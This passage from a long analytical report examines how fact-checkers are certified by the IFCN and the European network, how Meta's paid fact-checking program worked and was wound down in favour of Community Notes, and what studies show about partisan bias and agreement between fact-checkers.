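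Between April and December 2020 the IFCN recorded 167 complaints about 11 signatories and judged 14 legitimate, which meant passing them to the assessor at the next renewal. Many of the rest came from a single source targeting one fact-checker. A very large number were about individual fact-checks on Facebook, which the IFCN does not consider its responsibility. It opened no official investigation that year. However, it asked StopFake, a Ukrainian signatory, to apply for renewal early because of concerns about its nonpartisanship, and then approved the application.

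In August 2019, Health Feedback, a branch of the fact-checker Science Feedback, rated false a Facebook video's claim that abortion is never medically necessary. Facebook told Live Action, an American anti-abortion group, that fact-checkers had marked two of its videos containing the claim. The IFCN opened a public investigation in September. It sent Science Feedback a questionnaire and gave it about a week to respond. It also warned that a signatory that refused to correct a violation could be suspended, according to Poynter (2019).

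The IFCN also brought in an outside assessor, Sarphan Uzunoglu, an assistant professor of multimedia journalism who had taken no public position on abortion. Uzunoglu found the verdict fair and accurate. Uzunoglu also reviewed how Science Feedback had chosen the claim, along with its ten most recent fact-checks, and found no bias in selection. But the article had not told readers that two people who had reviewed the evidence held positions in advocacy organizations. The IFCN ruled that this "fell short of the standards required of IFCN signatories," as Poynter reported, and informed Science Feedback. It did not announce a suspension.

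The ruling on disclosure was reasonable, and the IFCN also promised to address some of the issues in its review of the code. The current criteria require fact-checkers to disclose relationships that readers might think could influence a finding. But the ruling did not settle the argument. Live Action's president, Lila Rose, told Fox News that Facebook had overruled the medical judgment of thousands of obstetricians. A reader commenting below the ruling objected that Science Feedback had defined abortion as "ending a pregnancy," while opponents of abortion distinguish between intending a fetus's death and delivering it early in an emergency. Two fact-checkers could follow every criterion in the code and still disagree about that definition. A journalism scholar can judge whether a fact-checker followed its own method, but has no special authority on the medical question.

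Earlier in 2019, the IFCN looked into complaints that the founder of Alt News, an Indian fact-checker, had links to a political organization. It sent questions on June 13, received answers within a week and set the complaints aside after consulting the assessor, as Counterview (2019) reported. None of these cases led to an expulsion.

### When Meta enforced the code

Meta suspended RMIT FactLab from its fact-checking program on August 29, 2023, partly because FactLab's IFCN certification had expired. Australians were preparing to vote on the Voice, a proposed body to represent Indigenous people to Parliament. FactLab had labeled as false some Facebook posts about the length of the Uluru Statement from the Heart, the Indigenous declaration behind the proposal, and opponents of the Voice accused it of bias. AAP's *Meta suspends fact checker ahead of Voice referendum* reports that Meta also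 cited the bias allegations and the coming referendum.

The IFCN disagreed, telling the Australian news site Crikey that FactLab was in "good standing" and that it expected to renew the certification imminently. But Joseph did not mark FactLab compliant until October 19, five days after the referendum. FactLab's last fact-check for Meta before the suspension appeared on August 25, so it missed the final weeks of the campaign. Meta had apparently been working with an uncertified fact-checker without noticing. In a letter to a senator, quoted by ConservativeHome, Meta said it had "recently become aware" of the lapse.

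The senator, James Paterson, had asked Meta to review all of FactLab's past fact-checks. According to *Checking the facts on the checker*, a news report that Paterson republished, Meta replied that complaints about fact-checks should go to the IFCN. But the IFCN leaves such complaints to the signatory. Paterson could therefore get an answer about FactLab's certification but not an outside ruling on whether its verdicts were right.

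The case shows what fact-checkers gave up when Facebook adopted their code. The IFCN designed certification to help readers judge a fact-checker, and an administrative delay did not mean that FactLab's work had become less reliable. But once Facebook required its partners to be certified, the delay gave it a reason to suspend a fact-checker that was already under attack. Critics also had a new reason to complain to the IFCN, hoping a ruling would affect what Facebook did.

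The IFCN has its own conflict of interest. Its *International Fact-Checking Network Transparency Statement* lists Facebook and Google among its past funders, and Poynter (2018) reported that the Google News Initiative also paid for the online application system. The association decided who could qualify for a company's money while taking money from that company. Its public defense of FactLab is some evidence that the funding did not make it obedient to Meta, though one case cannot rule out subtler influence.

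### The European code

More than 40 European fact-checking organizations wrote a second code with financial support from the European Union. Like the IFCN's code, EFCSN's *European Code of Standards for Independent Fact-Checking Organisations* (2022) covers methods, ethics and transparency, but it is stricter on several points.

| | IFCN | EFCSN |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | Usually one | Two, neither of whom knows who the other is |
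| Vote to admit | Six votes from board members who work for signatories (2020) | Two-thirds of voting members of the Governance Body |
| Renewal | Every year, or every two years after five renewals | Every two years |
| Funders to name publicly | Those providing at least 5% of revenue | Main sources, including those over 5% of income, plus all online platforms and public funders |
| Ban after expulsion | At least two years | Three to five years |

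The funding rule is the most important difference. A European fact-checker that gets 2 percent of its income from Meta must disclose this, while the IFCN's 5 percent rule would not require disclosure. The European network also sees a confidential list of smaller funders. Its assessments are more independent too, because the two assessors don't know each other's identity and so cannot easily agree on a convenient answer, and a rejected applicant can appeal to two new assessors.

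The network also consults its members in the applicant's country before voting. They are likely to know about the applicant's hidden political ties, but they may also be its direct competitors. Their opinions are not binding.

The European network can go slightly further than the IFCN on complaints. It will consider a complaint about a single article if the article seriously breaches the code, and its complaints reviewer can ask for a correction within seven working days. But it does not offer a general appeal against verdicts.

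### Disclosure, accuracy and omission

An assessor can confirm much of either code by looking at a website, such as whether it has a corrections policy and whether its fact-checks link to their sources. Joseph wrote a full paragraph about how hard it was to find FactLab's contact link, but gave each of the four criteria on sources one sentence saying that FactLab met it, with no example. To check whether the verdicts were right, Joseph would have had to research a sample of the claims again, and an assessor's fee of a few hundred dollars would not pay for that.

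According to the European code, neither the assessors nor the Governance Body can verify what members declare about their finances, so disclosure depends partly on trust and partly on the threat of sanctions if a false statement comes to light.

Disclosure can also harm an honest fact-checker. In October 2026 several Albanian media outlets used the published accounts of Faktoje, an Albanian member of the European network, to question its funding and independence. EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026) condemned this as a coordinated campaign that took the figures out of context. Faktoje connected the attacks to its work for Meta during a period of protests. This account comes from a network defending its own member, but critics can use a list of funders against a fact-checker without finding any fault in its fact-checks.

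Neither code gives assessors much guidance on the claims a fact-checker ignores. Counting checks of each party would be a poor test, as the signatories recognized when they revised the IFCN code in 2019. Poynter reported that Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who led the revision, argued that forcing equal numbers "creates a false balance and harms honest debate," because rival sides don't make equal numbers of checkable claims. Under the revised code, signatories should choose claims mainly by their reach and importance, which is sensible but leaves plenty of room for judgment.

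The assessor sees only fact-checks that the applicant has published, and the applicant picks the ten meant to prove its nonpartisanship. The applicant could check every claim in those ten carefully while overlooking false statements by politicians its staff like. To detect this, the assessor would need a record of the claims that editors considered and dropped, and none of the 31 criteria requires one. A code for AI evaluators could have the same gap. An assessor could read a contract and confirm that an AI company had no veto over the evaluator's report, but could not learn from the contract which dangers the evaluator had never tested for.

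## What happened when platforms became the main paying customers?

In November 2016 fact-checkers from around the world published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder. A month later Facebook started a program that paid fact-checkers to judge its users' posts. The money helped new organizations open in many countries and became the main source of income for some fact-checkers.

A customer as large as Meta, Facebook's parent company, could influence fact-checkers' verdicts, influence which subjects they checked, or leave them short of money by ending its payments. The evidence that Meta changed verdicts is weak, but there is better evidence that it influenced which subjects were checked. The danger of losing its money became obvious in January 2025.

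### How Meta's program worked

One fact-checker interviewed for *From Public Reason to Public Health* (Graves, Bélair-Gagnon and Larsen, 2023) said a typical item was the claim that putting sliced onions in your socks will "detoxify you overnight." A post like this could reach a partner through a list of suspicious posts that Meta supplied. "We can reject what they suggest," one partner said in *When politicians make claims, we are journalists* (2026), a study of fact-checkers in the European Union. Partners could also pick posts that Meta had not suggested. The partner then researched the claim, published an article on its own website and rated the post.

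*Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) describes how Meta acted on fact-checkers' ratings. The paper is by the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions about users' content. Meta attached a notice to posts rated false, altered or partly false and notified the people who had posted them. It could also show the posts to fewer people, stop recommending them and refuse to run them as advertisements. Users who kept posting such material received strikes.

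Meta told the European Union that it had demoted about 13.9 million pieces of content in the EU because of fact-checkers' ratings, according to *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* (2025), a commentary on the program. Fact-checkers could not have read that many posts, so Meta's software must have applied each rating to many copies of the same content.

Meta paid partners for each fact-check, up to a monthly limit. This gave them a reason to choose claims they could refute quickly. One partner complained to Graves and colleagues about others in the program who went for "the lowest hanging fruit to make a buck."

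Meta let its partners decide the rating but controlled nearly everything else. Partners could not delete posts. Cazzamatta confirmed this in *From moderation to chaos* by examining 2,053 articles from 16 partners in Europe and Latin America. Posts came down after a check in only about 30 percent of cases, and many of those that stayed up had no label. Meta also set up the procedure for appealing a rating.

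Meta also exempted politicians from fact-checking. The exemption covered candidates, current office holders, many of their senior appointees, and parties and their leaders. Meta cited free expression and respect for the democratic process, and one partner said the company had argued that politicians already face public scrutiny. Another partner pointed out that in their country a person only had to run for a county council to qualify, "and you can lie your heart out!" After complaints, Meta let that partner rate candidates who had never held office or whose party had never won a seat, at least until an election was called.

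Meta's exemption for politicians reversed the priorities of the first fact-checkers. PolitiFact had started by checking the most powerful people. Under Meta's rules, a senator could invent a false claim and post it freely, while a user with a small following could lose reach for repeating it.

### Did Meta change the verdicts?

Snopes, one of the first partners in Facebook's fact-checking program, left in February 2019. It said it was evaluating the costs of the work and wanted to be sure that helping a platform was good for its own readers and staff. This suggests the terms were poor, at least for Snopes, but it is not evidence that Facebook interfered with its findings.

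More direct accusations came in August 2020. *Fast Company* reported that Facebook was quietly pressing fact-checkers to change their rulings. Craig Silverman and Ryan Mac reported in BuzzFeed News that Facebook gave American conservatives preferential treatment, and that employees had stepped in to get fact-checks removed from conservatives' posts.

Reports like these show that staff intervened in particular cases, but not how often. They suggest that interference was easiest with penalties, because Meta controlled them. It could placate an angry publisher by lifting a strike or removing a label. The fact-checker's article would stay online unchanged, and its readers would not know that the rating no longer had any effect on Facebook.

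Partners in the European study reported little pressure on their verdicts. One had sometimes rated posts by people whose status as politicians was unclear, and said Meta had never asked for a rating to be removed. Meta's own figures fit this account. It reversed 1,849 of the 13.9 million demotions in the European Union, or about 0.01 percent, though reversals would also be rare if few users knew how to appeal.

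For *Defending fact-checking partnerships with platform companies*, Farkas and Bengtsson interviewed 12 fact-checkers from 12 European countries about taking platforms' money. They compare the answers to newspapers' longstanding claim that a "wall" separates their journalists from their business side. Such a wall can exist, but fact-checkers have an obvious interest in saying that platforms don't interfere with their work. Someone who softened a verdict to protect a contract might not admit it in an interview, or might not have noticed doing it. The evidence suggests that Facebook staff occasionally interfered, mostly on behalf of influential users, but it doesn't support the idea that partners routinely wrote what Meta wanted.

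### From politicians to viral posts

Fact-checkers call the work of refuting hoaxes and rumors on social media "debunking," to distinguish it from checking politicians. Social media posts were the target of 5 percent of the world's fact-checks in 2016 and about two-thirds by 2020, according to figures by Thomas Van Damme that Graves and colleagues cite. The total number of fact-checks grew fivefold between 2018 and 2020, so a smaller share for politicians did not necessarily mean fewer checks of them.

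The change began at about the same time as Meta's payments, and some fact-checkers think the money caused it. One who had never worked for a platform told the researchers that claims by national politicians were going unchecked because Facebook's money drew fact-checkers to "silly claims about a horse dewormer." A partner said their organization would have done more debunking even without Facebook's program, but not "nearly as much as we're doing."

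However, Van Damme found a comparable increase in debunking among fact-checkers outside the program. If Meta's money were the whole explanation, their increase should have been much smaller. Fact-checkers had other reasons to take up debunking. Fabricated news stories caused widespread alarm after the 2016 American election, and in 2020 the pandemic produced many medical rumors with no identifiable author. Some fact-checkers also concluded that absurd stories could be deadly. The founder of an Asian outlet pointed to India, where rumors on Meta's messaging service WhatsApp had led to lynchings that killed more than 31 people.

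Meta may still have influenced fact-checkers it did not pay. An organization that hoped to become a partner had reason to do the kind of work Meta paid for, and new organizations copied the established ones. The comparison between partners and non-partners would not detect this influence. It seems most likely that fact-checkers would have turned toward debunking anyway, and that Meta's money made the shift larger and kept it going.

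Partners defend the arrangement by saying that debunking pays for their political work. One told a conference that the program was "boosting our ability to do more political fact-checking." In the European study, more than 70 percent of the partners surveyed thought their organization checked politicians often or very often. They published these checks on their own websites, where Meta's exemption did not apply. But the survey included only 23 fact-checkers in the European Union, not all of them partners, and an organization that checks one politician for every ten rumors could still answer "often."

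Meta pays a fact-checking partner nothing for spending a week on a minister's budget claim. This gives partners a reason to check other claims instead, even if no one at Meta tells them to. The pressure is strongest for organizations with no other income. A news agency with other income can afford to assign a reporter to the budget anyway.

Debunking also changed who the work was for. Graves, Bélair-Gagnon and Larsen describe a "public reason" model, in which journalists inform citizens who then make up their own minds, and a newer "public health" model, in which the aim is to keep harmful material from spreading. Someone at an outlet that relied mainly on platform contracts said that as a journalist they had wanted as many readers as possible, but in fact-checking "the goal is for people not to read the story."

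Debunkers had good reasons for this. They try to choose rumors that are already spreading, because an article about an obscure one can introduce it to people who would never have seen it. A demotion, unlike an article, also reaches people who never visit a fact-checker's website. An African partner told the researchers that rating a dangerous claim on Facebook reliably reduced how many people it misled. That had not been possible when a minister's false claim appeared in the newspaper.

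An organization whose work can succeed without being read has little reason to build an audience. If the platform leaves, the organization has few readers to ask for donations and few who would protest. *The weird governance of fact-checking and the politics of content moderation* (Vinhas and Bastos, 2023) argues that policies against misinformation put fact-checkers "in the position of unwitting online content managers." In Abbott's terms, fact-checkers had accepted a subordinate role in Meta's jurisdiction, supplying one of the inputs Meta used to decide what users could see.

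### How much of the money came from Meta?

The best figures come from the International Fact-Checking Network's yearly surveys of its signatories. The *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) and *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) each draw on 141 responses, from about four-fifths of the signatories.

| Share of organizations that | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had less revenue than the year before | 15.6% | 45.3% |
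| Cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Took part in Meta's program | 61.4% | 56.2% |
| Took part in TikTok's program | 12.9% | 14.6% |

In 2025, 56.9 percent of organizations depended on a single source for at least half of their income. For many of them, that source was Meta. Of the 85 organizations that reported Meta's share of their revenue, 37.7 percent said it was more than half, and 21.2 percent said it was more than three-quarters.

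The survey also asked organizations to describe their finances. About 67 percent chose "vulnerable" and 9 percent chose "in crisis." "Vulnerable" covered any organization that was still operating but had a structural weakness, such as short grants or dependence on one funder. That would describe many small nonprofits even in a good year. "In crisis" meant facing an emergency, such as trouble paying staff or possible closure within six months.

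The IFCN reported that Meta's program provided an average of 34.3 percent of organizations' revenue in 2025, down from 45.5 percent in 2024. Grants averaged 46.2 percent. The Meta figure is the one most likely to be quoted, but it is less reliable because the 2025 averages for all categories add up to 128.3 percent, even though the survey told each organization that its answers had to total 100. The most likely explanation is that the IFCN averaged each category only over the organizations that entered a number for it.

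This means 34.3 percent is not Meta's share of the field's total income. Even a correct average would not measure that share, because it would give an organization with a $20,000 budget the same weight as one with a $1 million budget.

The drop from 45.5 percent is doubtful too, because the 2024 averages add up to 172.3 percent. If we scale each year's categories to total 100, Meta's share was about 26 percent in 2024 and 27 percent in 2025. The surveys also asked organizations which range their Meta income fell into. If we use the midpoint of each range, organizations with income from the program got roughly half their revenue from it in both years. The clearer change is that fewer organizations took part.

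The 2025 survey probably understates the damage in one respect, because organizations that had closed by February 2026 could not answer it. It also cannot show how much of the damage Meta caused. The United States government closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, in 2025, which reduced media spending in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. Meta had formally ended its program only in the United States.

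### The end of the American program

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using fact-checkers in the United States, accusing them of political bias. Some partners told *Wired* that the decision had "blindsided" them.

Meta said of the program in 2021, "We know this program is working," and it published no data in 2025 to show that this had changed. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* argues that Meta gave up fact-checking to win favor with Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency. Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg and the company, said the decision was probably a response to those threats. The timing and the lack of data fit this explanation, but the commentary infers Meta's motive from public events. Zuckerberg may also have disliked the program for years and seen a chance to end it.

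The partners could not prevent Meta from ending their contracts, even by meeting every criterion in the IFCN's code. The code protected them against charges of poor work, but Meta did not have to prove poor work to drop them.

PolitiFact, one of the partners that lost this income, moved staff from the Meta project to a new section on health claims and kept its work for TikTok, according to iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism project. "It's a good time for us," said Louis Jacobson, PolitiFact's chief correspondent, citing public interest in vaccines and in Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. PolitiFact was well known and had a parent organization, Poynter, so its experience may not be typical.

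Just after the announcement, the IFCN asked its signatories what they expected. About 29 percent thought they would cut staff and 8 percent thought they might have to close, while 23 percent expected no effect. By the end of the year, 38 percent had cut staff, though some of those cuts were due to the loss of foreign aid.

Fact-checkers also published slightly less. Many tag their work with ClaimReview so that search engines can identify the articles as fact-checks. The Reporters' Lab (2025) counted about 40,500 tagged articles in the first five months of 2024 and about 38,000 in the same months of 2025, 6 percent fewer. Some decrease was likely anyway, since 2024 was an unusually busy year for elections. Ryan's census shows that most projects survived.

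### What Community Notes covers instead

Meta replaced its American partners with Community Notes, which uses an algorithm developed by X (formerly Twitter). Adult users whose accounts are more than six months old can apply to write notes that add context to a post and link to a source. Other contributors rate each note as helpful or not. Meta publishes a note only if enough contributors who usually disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful.

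| | Fact-checking program | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges a post | Certified fact-checkers, for a fee | Volunteers |
| Politicians' posts | Exempt | Eligible |
| Opinions | Exempt | Eligible |
| Effect on the post's reach | Meta can reduce it | None |
| Strikes against the user | Yes | No |

Volunteers can add notes to some posts that fact-checkers were not allowed to rate, such as a senator's. The Oversight Board cites research in which the combined judgments of ordinary people were nearly as accurate as those of professional fact-checkers. Other research suggests that people see notes as more legitimate than generic warning labels, perhaps because notes include an explanation and have support from people who usually disagree.

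The requirement for agreement also keeps most notes from appearing. Meta has not released enough data for the board to assess its system, so the board relied mainly on studies of X. In one, X published only 8.3 percent of proposed notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then, most people who would ever see the post had seen it. In another, 74 percent of misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note never displayed it. Agreement is hardest to reach on the most divisive claims, so notes may be scarcest on the posts where correction is most important.

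Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts on a given day as it did under its old fact-checking program. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, an article in the online publication Indicator, Mantzarlis (2026) tested whether Community Notes appear on the posts that professionals consider false. Of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the French news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, only 3.0 percent had a note, compared with 20.5 percent on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York City's mayoral election.

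Meta's number and Indicator's can both be right, because volunteers may be adding many notes to posts other than the ones AFP checked. AFP's choices are not a random sample of falsehoods on Instagram, and some of its subjects may have mattered less than what volunteers were correcting. Meta also replied that its system is newer than X's and needs time. Alexios Mantzarlis is a former director of the IFCN and so is not a neutral observer, but anyone with AFP's articles and an Instagram account can repeat the count. The finding is good evidence that notes are not doing the work fact-checkers used to do.

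Community notes also depend on fact-checkers. On X, professional fact-checks are among the sources that contributors cite most often. The Oversight Board therefore expects cuts in support for fact-checkers to make notes worse, especially in countries with few other reliable sources. Meta would then benefit from fact-checkers' research without paying for it.

Under both systems, Meta has kept the right to delete the most dangerous falsehoods. In *Community Notes PAO* (2026), a response to the board, Meta says it still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes such as elections.

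### Partners outside the United States

In early 2025 the IFCN expected Meta to phase out the program worldwide by 2026, but this has not happened. The Oversight Board cites press reports that Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers for 2026 for less money. When the board asked whether the list of countries with fact-checking partners would stay the same, Meta answered that it was "subject to change periodically."

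In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Users there can sign up and write notes, but other people can't see the notes yet. *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026) reported that Meta was suggesting its work with fact-checkers could end. Fourteen organizations in the region belong to Meta's fact-checking program, according to *Checagem profissional de conteúdo nas redes vive crise na América Latina* (Reta, 2026).

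The Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat Community Notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, as Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported. The board had been more cautious in March, when it declined to recommend keeping or ending the fact-checking program because Meta had not asked. It also warned then against introducing notes in countries with repressive governments until Meta could show it could protect contributors' identities. Meta's test includes Nicaragua and Venezuela. The board can advise Meta but cannot stop its plans, so Latin American partners are in much the same position as the American ones were in 2024, though they have been warned.

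Meta left Brazil, its largest market in the region, out of the test. Ivan Paganotti, a journalism professor at the University of São Paulo, told Reta that Brazilian regulation had forced platforms to develop ways of controlling and verifying content, and that Meta would not necessarily make the same decision there. If Paganotti is right, Meta's fact-checking partners in Brazil have some protection that their neighbors lack. The European Union also has rules that encourage platforms to work with fact-checkers, which may help explain why Meta has kept its program there. But Google announced in early 2025 that it would not add fact-checking to its search engine or YouTube there, whatever the rules required.

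## Were fact-checkers biased?

When Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking program in January 2025, he said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. People who call fact-checkers biased may mean that they single out one party's statements for checking, judge that party more harshly, or all share one political outlook. Some add that platforms use fact-checkers' verdicts to suppress speech. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a newsroom full of Democrats could still rate statements fairly, and even a fair rating could shrink someone's audience on Facebook.

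### Choosing which statements to check

Eric Ostermeier, a researcher at the University of Minnesota, tallied 13 months of PolitiFact's ratings and published the results in February 2011 on the university's blog, Smart Politics (2011). PolitiFact had checked current and former Republican and Democratic officeholders about equally often, but had given the two groups very different ratings.

| Rating | Republicans | Democrats |
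|---|---|---|
| True | 29 (15%) | 28 (16%) |
| Mostly True | 31 (16%) | 48 (27%) |
| Half True | 30 (16%) | 59 (33%) |
| Barely True (now Mostly False) | 27 (14%) | 22 (12%) |
| False | 51 (27%) | 18 (10%) |
| Pants on Fire | 23 (12%) | 4 (2%) |
| Total | 191 | 179 |

Republicans received 74 of PolitiFact's 98 ratings of False or Pants on Fire, even though Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress for almost the whole period. Ostermeier assumed for the sake of argument that each rating was fair and asked how PolitiFact had chosen the statements.

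We can't tell from these totals whether PolitiFact's choices were biased. Suppose its staff pick 100 statements from each party. If Republicans' statements are false three times as often, a neutral choice will produce about three times as many False ratings for Republicans. If the parties are equally honest but the staff go looking for Republican errors, the totals could be the same. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know about the statements PolitiFact passed over. Ostermeier conceded that one party might make more false claims.

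Bill Adair, then PolitiFact's editor, replied that the staff chose claims by news judgment and that liberals had complained the same week about its False ratings of President Obama. MinnPost's *Politifact responds to U researcher's anti-GOP bias claim* (2011), which published his reply, gives little weight to the argument that a target of both sides must be doing something right. But it also says that proving selection bias would require showing that PolitiFact pursued Republican claims while ignoring similar Democratic ones.

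Adair's own account of how PolitiFact chose statements to check gives critics a better argument. In 2009 he said PolitiFact would check a statement if "we think that an elected official or talk show host is wrong." If the staff find one party's claims more suspicious, they will check more of that party's false claims without intending to. Adair also compared PolitiFact's running totals for each politician to the statistics on "the back of a baseball card," which encourages readers to treat the totals as a measure of honesty. Unlike a batting average, which covers all of a player's official at-bats, the totals cover only the statements PolitiFact's staff picked.

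Later counts had the same problem. In 2013 the Center for Media and Public Affairs at George Mason University found that PolitiFact had rated 32 percent of Republican claims and 11 percent of Democratic ones False or worse, according to LegBranch's *Are Members of Congress "Truthful?"* (2013). People interpreted such figures according to their politics. The left-wing magazine The Nation reported Ostermeier's count under the headline "Reality Bites Republicans." The conservative site The Federalist argued in 2016 that PolitiFact slanted its ratings against Republicans, though it admitted it is "extremely hard to pin down" which facts PolitiFact declines to check.

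Checking both parties equally often would not solve the problem, as the IFCN's signatories recognized when they revised their code. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Good Way to Fact-Check Public Figures in Real Time?* points out that equal attention would even favor a party that made more false claims. By this argument, Ostermeier's nearly equal totals of 191 and 179 could be a sign of leniency toward Republicans.

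*The Washington Post* recorded 30,573 false or misleading claims that Donald Trump made during his first term as president, the closest thing to a full list of one politician's false statements. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) searched that database for 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, and could not find 116 of them (22.6 percent). Some may be missing because the Post considered them only mildly misleading, and the copy used in the study left out the mildest category. Even so, the Post's team was trying to record everything and probably missed many claims that PolitiFact thought worth checking. No comparable list covers politicians from both parties.

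### Do the parties spread falsehoods equally?

Researchers can measure how much misinformation each side spreads instead of studying fact-checkers' choices. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) covers 9,000 Twitter users. In October 2020, half had used a hashtag supporting Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

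Differences in what the users shared could explain that gap without bias. The Trump group had posted four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the quality of the 60 sites in the study. Because anyone who thinks fact-checkers are biased would doubt those ratings, the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the sites, and found the same fourfold difference. Mosleh (2024) wrote in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, "This can't be written off as the result of political bias in the ratings."

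The study was about Twitter's enforcement of its rules, so it bears on PolitiFact only by analogy. It also assessed whole websites, and a poor site can publish a true story. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined individual posts using X's Community Notes, which appear only with agreement from people who usually disagree. Between January 2023 and June 2024, contributors proposed about 218,000 notes in English on posts by Republicans or Democrats, 60 percent of them on Republicans' posts. Of the 19,569 notes that appeared, 70 percent were on Republicans' posts, 2.3 times the Democratic share.

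The requirement for agreement raised the Republican share, when it should have lowered it if Democratic contributors had merely been attacking Republicans. Democrats also wrote more posts on X than Republicans did, so the difference didn't come from having more Republican posts to flag. The researchers inferred people's party, mostly from the accounts they followed, and the ratio fell as low as 1.7 under one method. Volunteers choose which posts to write notes on, so this study also has a selection problem, though a milder one than Ostermeier's.

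Most of these users were not politicians, the group PolitiFact was founded to check. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found a similar difference among politicians. Untrustworthy websites accounted for 5.9 percent of the links Republican politicians shared in 2016–2018 and 11.3 percent in 2020–2022. For Democratic politicians, the figure stayed below 1 percent.

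Together these studies make it likely that fair fact-checkers would have given Republicans more False ratings in recent years, so unequal totals alone are not enough to show bias. But PolitiFact could still have been biased, because a fact-checker can exaggerate a real difference. If Republicans made twice as many false claims and received three times as many False ratings, part of the gap would be due to bias, and none of these studies could detect it. The studies also cover 2016 to 2024, so they provide little evidence about whether Ostermeier's suspicion was right in 2010.

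### Would another fact-checker reach the same verdict?

Fact-checkers' verdicts are easier to test than their choices of what to check, because two fact-checkers sometimes check the same claim. But scholars disagree about what agreement between fact-checkers would prove. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and that they rate predictions before anyone can know whether they will come true. They thought both habits assumed that facts are never open to interpretation, which leaves no room for honest political argument about them.

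Michelle Amazeen, a scholar of mass communication, replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler (2013) had taken examples from organizations that did not check facts regularly or consistently. She had compared how the leading fact-checkers judged campaign advertisements from 2008 and 2012 and found that they mostly agreed. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* (2015) that shared political bias could explain this agreement as easily as shared access to the truth.

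Uscinski was right that agreement does not prove accuracy. Disagreement tells us more, because if two fact-checkers often contradict each other, at least one of them is often wrong. Researchers therefore count how often fact-checkers agree. The usual tool is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the fact that two people rating at random will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

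A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose fact-checkers A and B rate the same 100 statements. They agree on 20 obvious truths and 40 obvious falsehoods. The other 40 are ambiguous, and each fact-checker in effect flips a coin between Half True and Mostly False.

| | B: True | B: Half True | B: Mostly False | B: False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
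| **A: True** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A: Half True** | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **A: Mostly False** | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **A: False** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The two fact-checkers agree on 80 of the 100 statements. Each rates 40 percent of them False and gives each of the other three ratings to 20 percent, so chance would produce agreement of 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.28. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.72. On a common scale, which *KTRL+F* (2023), a paper on document search, uses to grade its own raters, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement. But on the 40 ambiguous statements, the two agree half the time, as chance predicts, so kappa there is 0.

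Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found much the same pattern when comparing PolitiFact with the Post's Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often around "Half True" and "Mostly False." According to the conservative site The Patriot Post, the two fact-checkers gave equivalent ratings to 49 of the 77 claims they had in common, for a kappa of 0.47, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 31 percent. An article on another conservative site was titled *Study Confirms Fact-Checkers Are In Fact Bad at Their Jobs*, though a kappa of 0.47 counts as "moderate" agreement on the common scale.

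An early draft of Lim's study had caused more alarm by reporting that 14 of 70 statements received "two completely opposite ratings." Poynter (2017) showed that this was misleading because Lim had put both organizations' ratings on a five-point scale and then divided the scale in two, so that neighboring ratings on either side of the divide counted as opposites. The same division would turn all 20 disagreements between Half True and Mostly False in the example above into contradictions. On Lim's five-point scale, neither organization had given one of the two worst ratings to a claim that the other considered entirely true. Poynter has close ties to PolitiFact, but anyone can check this against Lim's figures. Poynter also explained that Amazeen's results had looked so much better because Amazeen had treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same.

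Kappa can also make fact-checkers look less consistent than they are. When nearly all the ratings are alike, the agreement expected by chance is very high, and a few disagreements can bring kappa down to around zero. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters agreed on 98 of 100 items but had a kappa of 0 because one had given every item the same answer. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are false, which can make their ratings mostly alike too, so researchers should report raw agreement alongside kappa.

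Markowitz and colleagues compared the Post's and PolitiFact's ratings for 109 of Trump's statements. The correlation was 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. The Post nearly always gave its worst ratings to statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but its ratings looked random for statements that PolitiFact rated Half True. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land in New York.

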